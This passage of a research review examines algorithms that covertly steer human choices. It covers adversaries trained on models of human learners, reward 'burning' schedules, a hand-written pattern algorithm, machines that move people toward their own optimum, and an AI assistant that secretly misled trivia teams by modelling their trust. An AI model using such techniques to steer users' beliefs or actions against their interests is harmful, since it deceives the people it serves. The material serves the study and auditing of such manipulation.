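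Xie and colleagues did not test shaping, and newer models may do better. Their result counts mainly against a shaper that relies on explicit reasoning about the learner's beliefs. ShapeLLM did not need such reasoning because it learned from which of its own moves led to higher reward over several of the learner's updates.

### From language-model learners to people

All the learners in these experiments were programs, and most were updated by reinforcement learning on a fixed score. For the results to carry over to conversations with people, the shaper would have to work on someone it had not trained with, because nobody will play thousands of rounds while it improves. It would have to steer through open-ended language, where the person's goals are not listed in the prompt as a table of points. It would also have to cope with people who notice unfair treatment and refuse to cooperate, as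 many of the students facing extortionate programs did.

The effect would also have to outlast the conversation, because misleading someone into accepting one bad offer is not shaping.

An experiment could test this by randomly assigning people to one of two versions of the same model, one trained for reward within a single conversation and the other for reward across many. Weeks later, researchers would compare how the two groups behaved with a different partner. If the groups differed, correcting any false expectations the participants had formed could help separate a change in belief from a new habit or preference.

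## Adversaries trained on a model of human choice

M-FOS needed thousands of fresh learners for practice, more than people can supply, but a shaper can practise on programs that imitate people instead. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) fitted small neural networks to the recorded choices of hundreds of people, trained shapers to control those networks, and then tested the shapers on new people. In all three tasks, people's behaviour moved in the direction the researchers had chosen. The shapers received no information about a person except that person's actions in the game, and in one task they did not receive even that.

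Dezfouli and colleagues call each shaper an adversary, including one whose goal was to equalise two players' earnings.

### From recorded choices to a trained adversary

The method starts with people playing a task in its ordinary form, with nobody trying to steer them. The researchers fit a recurrent neural network to these people's choices. After each choice, the network receives the action, the reward and whatever the person sees next. It updates its internal state $x_t$ and gives a probability for each possible next action. Fitting means finding the weights $\Theta$ that minimise

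$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta)=-\sum_n\sum_t\log \pi^n_t(a^n_t),$$

where $\pi^n_t(a^n_t)$ is the probability the network gave to the action that person $n$ actually took on trial $t$. LOLA agents modelled each other by the same criterion, but they estimated only a current policy. The network here is a learner model, so it also predicts how a person's choices will change with experience.

The researchers then freeze the learner model's weights. The model can still learn within a game because its internal state keeps changing, much as a language model adapts in context.

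Next, a reinforcement learning agent, the adversary, plays against the frozen network. It sees $x_t$ and makes a choice $c_t$, such as which option will pay on the next trial. The network acts, its state changes, and the adversary scores whenever the result serves its goal:

$$\max_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R_t\Big],\qquad c_t\sim\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x_t),\qquad x_{t+1}=g_\Theta(x_t,a_t,c_t).$$

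Here $R_t$ is the adversary's score and $g_\Theta$ is the frozen network's rule for updating its state. For the first task, the researchers trained adversaries with 18 combinations of settings, for up to 900,000 iterations each, and kept the one that did best over 2,000 simulated games.

When a new person plays, the learner model takes in the person's actions and rewards and no longer makes the choices itself. The adversary uses the model's internal state as an estimate of what the person has learned so far.

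Like M-FOS, the adversary plans many steps ahead over the learner's state and does not differentiate through the learner's update. For M-FOS, that state was a policy that changed between episodes, while here it is a summary of one person's history that changes after every choice. M-FOS also trained against the kind of learner it would later face, whereas this adversary trains against a learner model, and differences between that model and real people can reduce its influence.

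### Twenty-five rewards on each side

In the first task, a person chose between two squares 100 times. After each choice, a smiley face meant they had earned a cent and a sad face meant they had not. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether each square would pay. Its goal was to make the person choose one square, the target, as often as possible. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game, so it could not win by rewarding only the target.

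Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the learner model to 484 people who had played without an adversary. They then tested the adversary on 157 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. These workers chose the target square 70% of the time, although the two squares had the same number of rewards.

The adversary managed this through timing. A reward paid out only if the person picked that square on that trial, and people did not see what the other square would have paid. The adversary assigned the target's rewards to trials on which the person was likely to pick the target. It also assigned many of the other square's rewards to those trials, so that the person would miss them, which Dezfouli and colleagues call "burning" the rewards. The person could have earned the burned money, but burning it did not lower the adversary's score, which counted only choices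 of the target.

Suppose the adversary places all 25 rewards for each square on trials when the person is 90% likely to choose the target. The person will find about 22.5 of the target's rewards and 2.5 of the other square's. If they choose the target 70 times and the other square 30 times, the target will seem to pay 32% of the time and the other square 8%, though each had a reward on 25% of the 100 trials. The person finishes with about 25 cents, as much as they could expect from tossing a coin each time, so their total gives them little reason to suspect anything.

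In simulated games, once the learner model was choosing the target steadily, the adversary rewarded the target only now and then, which saved rewards for later and barely changed the model's preference. After a stray choice of the other square, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often. One simulated learner tended to return to the target after trying the other square without success, so the adversary put a reward on the other square immediately after each failed try, when the learner had just left it.

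Most likely, the participants' beliefs changed. What they saw was good evidence that the target paid more often, and nothing suggests that they came to value a cent differently. Some may also have formed a habit of clicking on one side. Dezfouli and colleagues did not ask participants how often they thought each square paid, or let them choose again after learning the truth, so we cannot tell from the data whether a false belief or a habit drove their choices.

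### Extra errors and a ten-round trust game

The second task involved much less learning. On each of 350 trials, a person saw either a "go" shape, which meant they should press the space bar, or a "no-go" shape, which meant they should not. Nine trials in ten were "go" trials. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes, and it received no information about the person's responses. The researchers had trained it on a learner model fitted to data from 770 people who saw the shapes in random order.

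The 139 people who faced the adversary made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 under random order. The adversary had moved "no-go" trials toward the end of the task, when people more often pressed the bar by mistake. It did not put them all there, presumably because people would then have stayed alert. Dezfouli and colleagues call the effect modest but point out that the task gives an adversary few ways to influence people. The case for calling the result shaping is weakest here, because the adversary changed only about two actions per person and could have done so by timing trials to coincide with lapses of attention.

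The third task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, an investor receives 20 units and sends some to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee returns any share of the tripled amount. People played the investor, and the adversary played the trustee, repaying 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of what it received. The researchers fitted the learner model to 232 people whose trustee repaid at random. These people generally invested more after a larger repayment.

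Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary to maximise its own earnings as the trustee over ten rounds. The trustee has to repay enough to attract investment, but it earns only what it keeps. The adversary made high repayments at first, later cut them sharply, and repaid nothing in the last round. If someone invested only 4 units early on, it might return 75% of the tripled amount, or 9 units, leaving the person with 25 units instead of the 20 they would have had by investing nothing. Across 209 people, it earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random. Investors probably came to expect higher repayments than they later received, but whether that makes the strategy manipulative depends on the definition of manipulation.

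The other adversary, the fair one, was scored only at the end of the game, on minus the difference between the two players' total earnings. In each round, an investor who sends $x$ units keeps $20-x$, and the trustee receives $3x$. An equal split gives each player $10+x$, which the trustee can reach only if $x$ is at least 5. The fair adversary therefore also had a reason to raise investment. It repaid a lot early on and later adjusted its repayments to the amount invested. When an investor sent 10 units, it returned about 30%, which left each player with roughly 20. When 155 people played against it, the gap in earnings was smaller than under random repayment or the selfish adversary.

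Both adversaries learned from the same data by the same algorithm, and only the reward differed. *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* reported a similar effect of changing the reward, but its learners were artificial rather than human. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024) applied a related method to a group sharing a pool of resources. Its researchers trained neural networks to imitate individual players' contributions, for use as virtual players.

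### How much depends on the learner model

Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary for the two-square task on data from 1,000 simulated Q-learners, which estimate each option's value. Without being given the Q-learning rule, the adversary led actual Q-learners to choose the target 73.4% of the time. Its strategy differed from the one that worked on people. In the first half, it gave the target only a few rewards and the other square none. Near the end, it used up the other square's rewards on trials when the learner was likely to choose the target.

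The researchers then tested each adversary on the other's learner, again in simulation. The adversary built for people brought the model of Q-learners to the target only 55.2% of the time, and the one built for Q-learners brought the model of people to the target 58.1% of the time. Random timing would give 50%, so these results suggest that most of an adversary's influence comes from fitting its particular kind of learner.

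Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, had found the same pattern in their own simulations. They use "choice engineering" to mean shaping people's choices with quantitative models, whereas choice architecture relies on qualitative principles, such as the idea that first impressions count. They designed the task with two options and 25 rewards for each, and simulated several reward schedules on a Q-learner. CATIE, in the table below, is a rival model of human choice that combines past averages, trends, inertia and exploration.

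| Schedule | Target choices if fixed in advance | Target choices if adapted to each choice |
|---|---|---|
| Designed for a Q-learner | 64% | 70% |
| Designed for a CATIE learner | 53% | 52% |
| All target rewards first, the others last | 55% | – |

A schedule built for the wrong learner did worse than simply putting the target's rewards first. Adapting to the learner's choices did not help when the model of the learner was wrong.

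### A winning entry with no learner model

Dan and Loewenstein ran an international competition in which researchers submitted schedules meant to influence people's choices, and 3,521 participants each played against one. Its designers wrote the winning algorithm, RaCaS, by hand from a hunch about psychology. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes how it works.

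RaCaS rewards the target option in a pattern that people can discover. At first, every second click on the target is rewarded, then every third, then every fourth, then every fifth. If the person tries the other option, the pattern stops and resumes only after they return to the target. RaCaS hides most of the other option's rewards by assigning them to trials on which the target is also rewarded, and saves the rest for the end. It uses a person's past choices but makes no numerical prediction of the next one.

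The 262 people who faced RaCaS chose the target 69.8% of the time. Two slightly different versions scored 70.4% and 69.2%, so the result does not depend on a single group of participants. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary, which used a fitted network and deep reinforcement learning, achieved almost exactly the same rate. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different participants, but it gives no sign that the learner model added much beyond good intuition. An AI system trained on a great deal of psychology might be able to design something like RaCaS without any data on the people it would steer.

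People who faced RaCaS earned about 25 cents on average, no more than they would have earned by choosing at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly between the options earned about 28 cents, while the others earned 24.6.

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues conclude that people value regularity for its own sake. If so, RaCaS exploited a preference participants already had. But hiding rewards also made the other option look worse, so a false belief about payoffs could explain part of the effect. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell whether predictability, a feeling of control or simple reinforcement attracted people to the pattern.

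Technion UK's *Beyond intuition* (2025), a press release about the organisers' results, reports that the most effective schedule used the CATIE model and significantly outperformed schedules based on Q-learning or intuition. RaCaS beat every other entry, so this claim can hold only for schedules fixed in advance. Even among those, the lead over intuition may have been small. In *Behind RaCaS*, the winning team recalls that its best fixed schedule, also built on intuition, reached about 64% and did not differ significantly from the winner among fixed schedules.

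### Programs that stand in for people

Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary led the simulated learner to the target 76.4% of the time, but people only 70% of the time. The researchers suggest that the people who supplied the training data may have differed from those in the test. More generally, they note that the learner model was trained only on ordinary play, so its predictions may be poor in the unusual situations an adversary creates. The adversary can then learn to exploit mistakes in the model that people don't make. They propose collecting data from people facing the adversary, refitting the learner model and repeating the process.

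A model can also predict people well and still be a poor substitute for them. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a task in which one of two options gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the odds suddenly reverse. A model that only repeats the last choice will predict most of a person's choices correctly, because people usually stick with the same option. When the model plays on its own, it keeps choosing the same option long after the reversal, whereas people switch within several trials.

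An adversary uses the learner model in two ways. When the adversary faces a real person, the model receives that person's actual choices and has to predict only the next one. During the adversary's training, the model makes the choices itself, so its errors can build up over the whole game. An adversary trained on a model that repeats its last choice would learn that it could stop rewarding the target option once the model had chosen it, but real people would soon stop choosing that option.

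Namazova and colleagues found this weakness in Centaur, a large language model that other researchers had trained to predict human decisions. According to *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026), Centaur's training data contained over 10 million choices from more than 160 experiments. Centaur predicted choices in the reversal task better than the language model it was built from. But when it played alone, it adapted only weakly to the reversal, and in some runs it never switched. It also failed to reproduce people's tendency to explore more when they have more choices left.

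Other results are more encouraging. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed theories of choice from experiments on Centaur, each with 25 synthetic participants. The paper reports that such theories can generalise to people. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found that ordinary language models can match the overall pattern of human responses but do not reliably reproduce effect sizes. Such a model might be good enough for a shaper to choose between two broad strategies, but less useful for timing individual rewards.

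Language models can also differ from people in ways that make them easier to steer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Testing in LLMs*, applied Dezfouli and colleagues' method to four models that are now several generations old, with a separate learner model and adversary for each:

| Learner | Chose the target before | Chose the target with an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30% | 68% |
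| GPT-4 | 57% | 93% |
| Gemini-1.5 | 38% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62% | 95% |

The three models that the adversaries steered most completely were also the most rigid. They tended to settle on one option after an early reward and stay with it even when it stopped giving rewards. A learner that never tries the other option cannot find the rewards there. People switched much more often after an unrewarded trial, which probably helped limit the adversary's influence over them.

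A learner model can also describe trust. In *Learning to Lie* (2025), teams of three people answered trivia questions with an AI assistant that was secretly working against them. The assistant's influence depended on how reliable people thought it was. It did not attack for the first 10 rounds, then spent the next 15 using a model of how the team's trust in it changed to decide how to mislead them. The attack pushed team scores significantly below the level projected from the first 10 rounds when the model was learned from data, but the drop was not statistically significant when the model was adapted from earlier research on trust. Only 25 teams took part, and a projection is a weaker comparison than a control group, but a direct comparison of the two attacks also favoured the model learned from data.

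### Predicting who can be steered

George, Iyer and colleagues (2026) claim in *Attractor Inversion* that people's baseline behaviour reveals in advance who is easier to steer. They study a two-option task and a go/no-go task, and replace the kind of network that Dezfouli and colleagues used with one of only four units. This looks like a reanalysis of the 2020 experiments, with a network small enough for a researcher to map its behaviour.

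Their main measurement is a fixed point, a state in which the network stays as long as its input does not change. If someone keeps choosing the same option and never gets a reward, the network's preference eventually settles at some level. George and colleagues report that this level was −0.24 in ordinary play and +1.11 under an adversary. If these numbers are log-odds of choosing that option, as their units suggest, the probability rose from about 44% to about 75%, so a lack of reward no longer turned people away from the option under the adversary.

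George and colleagues conclude that adversaries reshape the whole system of human decision-making instead of influencing one trial at a time. That conclusion may be too strong. People who have mostly found rewards on one side will favour that side, and a network fitted to their choices will reflect this even if the way they learn hasn't changed. To show that the adversary changed how people learn, researchers would have to give them a new task afterwards.

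The prediction is based on a correlation of −0.60 between a person's baseline fixed point and their susceptibility, which would explain about 36% of the variation between people. George and colleagues classify 36% of participants as resistant and describe them as nearly indifferent between the options at baseline. But if susceptibility means how far a person moved from their baseline, part of the correlation is probably an artefact. Someone whose baseline is unusually low by chance will tend to score higher next time, with or without an adversary. The reported slope of −0.86 is consistent with this, because a slope of −1 would mean that the final level did not depend on the baseline. A stronger test would measure people first, assign them at random to an adversary or to ordinary play, and check whether the baseline predicts the difference between the two groups.

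George and colleagues also propose an audit in which an auditor would fit one of these small networks to each user's behaviour log, calculate the fixed point for unrewarded choices, and flag users whose fixed point had drifted outside the natural range. This could detect an adversary without access to its code. But the auditor would need a record of behaviour that no algorithm had influenced, which may not exist for a service that has always personalised its feed. A user's fixed point could also drift for innocent reasons, such as a real improvement in one of the options. And a company could use the same method to target its most susceptible users instead of protecting them.

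### Small stakes, short games and unmeasured preferences

Dezfouli called the research "theoretical" but its implications "potentially quite staggering" in a news release from CSIRO (2021), the Australian science agency that employed him. Participants in his experiments received only 40 cents for taking part, plus a cent for each smiley face in the two-square task or for each unit they earned in the trust game. Someone who suspected that they were missing rewards on one square had only a few cents to gain by investigating. With a week's wages at stake, people might explore more and find the burned rewards, or they might become cautious and stay with whichever option had paid so far.

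The games were also short, at 10, 100 and 350 rounds, and the researchers did not contact participants again. A person who chose the left square 70 times may have had no preference for it an hour later. The adversary controlled every reward or every picture in the game, and participants had no other source of information. A recommender system has less control over what its users experience, but it can collect data on them for years.

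The researchers defined success in the three tasks by which key a person pressed or how much they invested, and did not measure preferences. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring them. In its randomised trial, 233 people discussed financial and emotional decisions with AI systems, some of which had hidden manipulative goals, and the analysis compared how participants' ratings of their preferences shifted after the interaction. It found that people were significantly susceptible to manipulation, and that a system with a simple manipulative objective could be as effective as one equipped with established psychological strategies. But someone may rate a product higher only because they now believe it works better, so a shift in ratings need not be a change in preference.

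## A machine that steers people toward its own optimum

Dezfouli and colleagues trained their adversaries on a model of the learner before testing them on people. In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) instead had their machine experiment directly on the person playing. It had no learner model, no data from earlier players and no estimate of what the person was trying to achieve. In less than seven minutes of play, it brought people close to the outcome that was best for the machine. The paper began as a preprint and appeared in *Scientific Reports* in August 2025.

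### A bar, a cursor and a hidden machine

The participants came from Prolific, an online platform for research studies. They moved a cursor left or right, and a black bar on the screen grew or shrank. Their only instruction was to keep the bar as small as possible. Its height depended on the cursor's position $h$, which ran from −1 at the left edge to +1 at the right, and on a number $m$ that the machine chose out of sight. The formula behind the bar was

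$$c_H(h,m)=\tfrac12h^2+\tfrac{7}{30}m^2-\tfrac13hm+\tfrac{2}{15}h-\tfrac{22}{75}m+\tfrac{12}{125}.$$

This is a cost, so lower is better. It reaches zero at $h=0.1$ and $m=0.7$. The bar showed the square root of the cost, which made small differences easier to see.

The machine had a cost of its own:

$$c_M(h,m)=\tfrac12m^2-hm+h^2.$$

This is lowest, at zero, when $h$ and $m$ are both zero, where the person's cost is 0.096. The two players' interests therefore partly conflict, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

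### How the machine's policy changes the person's best choice

Suppose the machine responds to the cursor in proportion, with the policy $m=Lh$. The person never sees the slope $L$, but it determines what the bar does when they move. Substituting $Lh$ for $m$ in the person's cost gives

$$c_H=\tfrac12\Big(1-\tfrac23L+\tfrac{7}{15}L^2\Big)h^2-\Big(\tfrac{22}{75}L-\tfrac{2}{15}\Big)h+\tfrac{12}{125}.$$

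For any $L$ this is a U-shaped curve in $h$. Its lowest point, where the derivative is zero, is the person's best reply:

$$h=\frac{22L-10}{35L^2-50L+75}.$$

The cost formulas give these outcomes for a person who finds the best reply. In the first row, the machine ignores the cursor and holds $m$ at −0.2.

| Machine's policy | Person's best $h$ | Resulting $m$ | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
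| $m=-0.2$ always | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| $m=0$ always | −0.13 | 0 | 0.087 | 0.018 |
| $m=\tfrac{5}{11}h$ | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |
| $m=h$ | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| $m=1.35h$ | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| $m=7h$ | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.185 |

At $h=m=0$, the slope of 5/11 makes two effects on the person's cost cancel. A small increase in $h$ raises the cost by 2/15 per unit of $h$, while the machine's resulting increase in $m$ lowers it by 22/75 per unit of $m$. With a steeper slope, the person could reduce their cost by increasing $h$, and with a shallower one, by decreasing $h$.

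The machine steers the person toward its optimum by removing the alternatives they would prefer, not by making that optimum more attractive. Under every policy of the form $m=Lh$, the person can put the cursor at zero and get a cost of 0.096. With any slope other than 5/11, they can also reach a lower cost, so the machine's optimal slope, 5/11, leaves the person worst off.

The same calculation shows that the machine can hold someone at a chosen point only if they care about $m$ at that point. Otherwise, it can't find a slope that offsets whatever they would gain by moving. If $m$ had no effect on the bar, for example, no policy would move anyone.

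### A fast machine lets the person lead

In the first experiment, the machine was a naive learner. It took a gradient step 60 times a second, each time moving $m$ a fraction $\alpha$ of the way toward $h$. Each of 20 people completed two 40-second trials at each of seven values of $\alpha$. At $\alpha=0$ the machine stayed at −0.2, and at $\alpha=1$ it copied the cursor immediately.

People settled near the Nash equilibrium at $h=m=-0.2$ when the machine held still, and near $h=m=0.2$, the Stackelberg outcome with the person as leader, when it copied them. The preprint's test statistics imply that the average cursor position went from about −0.18 to about 0.19. In theory, moving from the Nash to the Stackelberg outcome cuts the person's cost from 0.144 to 0.080 and leaves the machine's at 0.020.

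Chasnov and colleagues point out that the shift would not have happened if the person had also been following a simple gradient. Such a naive learner would end up at −0.2 however fast the machine was. People did better by steering the machine, which was the learner in this experiment, and they probably did not need to reason about it to do so. The machine reacted so quickly that the bar they saw after each move already included its response.

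That advantage depended on what people could see. Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, repeated the experiment with 30 people in each version and again found that faster machines moved play toward the outcome the person would choose as leader. Instead of only the current cost, another 30 people saw a grid of 49 dots around the cursor, each shaded by what the cost would be at that position if the machine's action stayed the same. Play moved back toward the Nash equilibrium, which is worse for the person. The shading assumed that the machine would not react, so anyone who followed it was behaving like a naive learner. A designer could therefore weaken a person's position by choosing which consequences to display, without changing the machine's policy.

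### An accurate model that made the machine worse off

In the second experiment, with 20 new people, the machine modelled how the person reacted to it. Trials came in pairs. The machine played $m=Lh$ in one and $m=Lh+\delta$ in the other, where $\delta$ is a small constant, and compared where the two players ended up:

$$\tilde L_H=\frac{h'-h}{m'-m}.$$

The result estimates how far the cursor moves when $m$ rises by one unit. At the starting slope of 1, the theoretical value is −0.2. The machine then adopted the best slope for a person who reacts in that way,

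$$L\leftarrow\frac{1-2\tilde L_H}{1-\tilde L_H},$$

which is about 1.17. People readapted to the new slope, the machine measured again, and the cycle ran ten times.

In theory, the slope rises to 1.35, where each player has a correct belief about how the other reacts and chooses the best action given that belief. Game theorists call this a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium. The preprint's statistics imply that people moved most of the way to this equilibrium, from about $h=m=0.19$ to $h=0.25$ and $m=0.33$.

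This left the machine worse off. At the predicted end point its cost is 0.043, more than double its starting value, while the person's cost falls from 0.080 to 0.060. The machine's estimates of how the person would react to a change in $m$ under the current policy were about right, but it then changed the policy, which changed what was best for the person. COLA's players in the tandem game also forecast each other correctly and still lost because of how they used the forecasts.

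### Moving people to the machine's optimum

The third experiment dropped the model of the person. The machine again played pairs of 20-second trials, but now the slopes differed, with $m=Lh$ in one and $m=(L+\Delta)h$ in the other. It recorded its own cost in each, once the person had had time to adjust, and moved $L$ in the direction that lowered that cost:

$$L\leftarrow L-\gamma\,\frac{c_M(L+\Delta)-c_M(L)}{\Delta},$$

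with a step size $\gamma$ of 2. Suppose the machine tries slopes of 1 and 1.1. If the person replies optimally to each, its cost is 0.0200 in the first trial and 0.0262 in the second. The estimated gradient is 0.062, and the next slope is about 0.88.

After ten such rounds, people were close to the machine's optimum. The test statistics imply that the average cursor position fell from 0.17 to 0.04 and the machine's cost from 0.019 to 0.004. By the formulas, the person's cost would be 0.096 at the machine's optimum, a fifth higher than the 0.080 it would be at the start. Compared with the start, then, the machine gained at the person's expense. But the same person would be better off than with the machine that held still at −0.2, so whether the person was harmed, and by how much, depends on the baseline.

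The preprint reports no significant difference between the final actions and the machine's optimum, but this is weak evidence that the machine brought people all the way to that optimum. The preprint states that 20 people took part, but the ratios between its test statistics and effect sizes fit a sample of about 10. The two tests on actions came close to significance ($P=0.07$ and $0.06$), and the final slope was still significantly above 5/11.

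The evidence for the direction of the effect is much stronger. Chasnov and colleagues repeated the experiment with a starting slope of zero, with nine different targets for the machine, and with cost formulas of a different shape. People moved to the machine's target each time. Each variation had only 18 to 20 people.

Participants could not have told from the task that they were losing ground. In a survey covering all the experiments, the median participant rated their performance −6 on a scale from −10 (perfect) to 10 (failure). They were largely right, because they had made the bar about as small as the machine's policy allowed.

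### How close this is to LOLA

The third experiment did with real people roughly what LOLA does with programs. With $Lh$ in place of $m$, the machine's cost is $h^2(\tfrac12L^2-L+1)$. Its gradient has two parts:

$$\frac{dc_M}{dL}=\underbrace{h^2(L-1)}_{\text{person stays put}}+\underbrace{h\,(L^2-2L+2)\,\frac{dh}{dL}}_{\text{person readapts}}.$$

At the starting slope of 1, where the person's best position is 0.2, the first part is zero, so a machine that treated the cursor as fixed would not change its policy. The second part is $0.2\times0.3=0.06$, so the machine's first step comes entirely from its influence on the person. LookAhead would also have stayed at 1, for the same reason it stayed at $x=0$ in the game of messages and answering time.

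LOLA accounts only for the learner's next update, but this machine waited for the person's behavior to settle before measuring the result, so it accounted for all the person's updates, as a Stackelberg leader would. It also committed to a rule for responding to the person instead of a single action. Game theorists call the outcome a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium. Committing to a rule can give a leader far more than committing to a single action, and in this game it let the machine reach its own optimum.

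Because the machine measured people's responses after they had settled, it needed little of the information about a learner that LOLA requires. It did not need the person's cost formula or learning rate, and it adjusted the slope using only its own cost, although it had to follow the cursor to carry out the policy. The calculation would have been the same whether people learned by gradient steps, by trial and error or by sweeping the cursor across the screen, as long as they ended near their best reply.

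The method depends on people readapting quickly, without being influenced by earlier trials. In the bar game, the best position depends only on the current slope, so two trials with the same person can be compared fairly. If the earlier trial had left a habit, that habit would also have affected the later result. Many human responses also take months to settle, and a machine that waited that long between steps would learn very slowly.

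Using a single number as the policy also helped keep the number of trials low. In a related method that Isa and colleagues later tested, a machine with two outputs responding to a person with two inputs needs five trials per round, one for each of the four slopes and one for comparison. By the same count, ten outputs and ten inputs would take 101 trials per round.

### Changing the consequences without changing the person

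Chasnov's (2024) doctoral dissertation on this research, *Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning Under Bounded Rationality*, describes the third result as "behavior manipulation". People's behaviour certainly changed, since they moved the cursor to a different place, and they presumably also picked up a rough sense of how the bar responded. The theory predicts that they would return to 0.2 if the machine went back to copying the cursor, so the influence lasts only as long as the policy does. The effect of the sleep reminders, by contrast, lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

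Press and Dyson's extortioner works in the same way, since its policy makes full cooperation the other player's best reply. Companies can do something similar. Suppose a delivery app gives better orders to couriers who accept more of the orders it offers. The company could make order quality depend slightly more on acceptance rate for a month, let the couriers adjust, and see whether its profit rose. By repeating this, it could find the most profitable setting without learning what the couriers wanted. However, couriers can leave the app, whereas the people in the bar game had no other source of small bars.

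A person could resist by refusing to adapt. If someone held the cursor at 0.2 whatever happened, the "person readapts" part of the gradient would vanish, and the machine's own rule would bring the slope back toward 1 and the person's cost toward 0.080. Starting early would add almost nothing to the person's cost. Once the slope had reached 5/11, moving to 0.2 would raise that cost from 0.096 to 0.112, and at the experiment's step size the cost would take about eight rounds to fall below 0.096 again, in an experiment that lasted only ten. The students who faced extortionate programs had a similar choice, and many refused, but they could see what the other player was getting.

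To resist deliberately, people would have to notice that the machine was adjusting its policy between trials. Chasnov and colleagues suggest that a person who reasoned about policies could reduce the machine's advantage, though the machine could then add another level of reasoning. They did not observe this. The dissertation recommends letting people choose policies as well as actions. That would make a large difference in the bar game, because a person who could set the slope would choose 7, which shrinks the bar to nothing and gives the machine a cost of 0.185.

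### Finding the person's optimum instead

A machine can also probe people in order to help them. Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025), in *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, tested a machine that was given neither a cost formula nor the person's cost. It had to find the values of $h$ and $m$ that the person would like best. Instead of a bar, participants kept a circle small. The circle's size depended on $\tfrac12h^2+\tfrac12m^2$, which is lowest when $h$ and $m$ are both zero.

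The machine starts with a guess, $(\hat h,\hat m)$, and each round of the simplest version has two trials. In one, it holds $m$ at $\hat m$ and records where the person puts the cursor, which becomes the new $\hat h$. In the other, it links $m$ to the cursor by the policy

$$m=(h-\hat h)+\hat m,$$

using the old guess, and records where $m$ ends up. That becomes the new $\hat m$.

Suppose the guess is $h=0.4$ and $m=0.5$. With $m$ held at 0.5, the person does best at $h=0$. With the link, $m$ is always 0.1 more than $h$, and the person does best at $h=-0.05$, which makes $m=0.05$. The new guess is $h=0$ and $m=0.05$, and each further round halves the remaining error in $m$. The link gives the person some control over $m$, and the machine learns from which way they move it, which they have no reason to do when the guess is right.

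Eighty people played this version, ten from each of eight starting guesses, and 20 people played each of three other versions in which the person, the machine or both controlled two numbers. The machine's guesses converged on the person's optimum in all four versions, and closely matched simulations in the simplest one. The machine used much the same probing to find people's optimum as it had used to move them to its own. The results differed because its goal had changed, just as different goals had produced the selfish and fair trustees that Dezfouli and colleagues trained.

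Like any method that infers what people want from their behaviour, this one needs an assumption about how they choose. Isa and colleagues assume that people pick the action with the lowest cost, given the machine's policy. This was reasonable for a circle on a screen, but it does not fit someone who watches videos until 4 a.m. while wishing they were asleep. A feed that used this algorithm would settle wherever the viewer stopped pulling, so it might well keep them watching until 4 a.m.

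Isa and colleagues say a key limitation of their work is that they prescribed the cost function themselves. The earlier experiments share this limitation. The researchers used a formula to score each outcome and told participants to care about the score, and Chasnov and colleagues paid every participant $2 regardless of the bar's height. The steering could not have changed what counted as a good outcome, so these experiments are evidence about control over people's actions but cannot show a change in their preferences.

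Isa and colleagues propose next to study cost functions that people already have, such as the energy they use when walking in a powered exoskeleton. Researchers can check that energy use independently by measuring the person's breath, but they have no such measurement for most of what people want from a machine. If months of use changed what a person liked, the algorithm would follow the change and output the result as the person's optimum.

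## A robot that plans how a person will learn

The machine in the bar game moved people to its own optimum without modeling what they had learned about the bar. A robot can instead model a person's beliefs or goals, predict how experience will change them, and choose its movements to bring about a particular change. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, built such a robot and used it to teach people to steer a mechanical arm. Their method covers a person's goals, preferences about how to do a task, and beliefs about how a machine moves. They tested all three on simulated people, but only beliefs about movement on real people.

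### Reading a belief from a command

The model gives the person an internal parameter, $\theta_H$. Depending on the task, it stands for their estimate of the arm's physics, the goal they are aiming at, or the weight they put on different features of a movement. It changes with what they observe:

$$\theta_H^{t+1}=f_L(\theta_H^0,\;x^{0:t+1},\;u_H^{0:t}).$$

The next value depends on the starting value $\theta_H^0$, every position $x$ of the arm up to the next moment, and every command $u_H$ the person has given. Nobody knows the function $f_L$, so the researchers have to estimate it.

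They can do so only if the parameter shows in what the person does. Tian and colleagues assume that people are "noisily optimal", which means that better commands are more probable but mistakes happen:

$$P(u_H\mid x;\theta_H)=\frac{e^{Q_H(x,u_H;\theta_H)}}{\int e^{Q_H(x,\tilde u;\theta_H)}\,d\tilde u}.$$

$Q_H$ is the long-run value of a command as the person currently sees it. *LOQA* made a similar assumption about artificial opponents, but here the values also depend on a belief or goal that keeps changing.

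Suppose an arm moves along a line, and a faulty motor makes every move fall short by $w$. If effort costs nothing, a person at position $x$ who wants to reach $g$ and estimates the shortfall as $\hat w$ will usually command

$$u_H=(g-x)+\hat w.$$

When the goal is one unit away, someone who doesn't know about the fault commands 1.0. If they command 1.1 on a later attempt from the same place, their estimate of the fault has presumably risen to 0.1.

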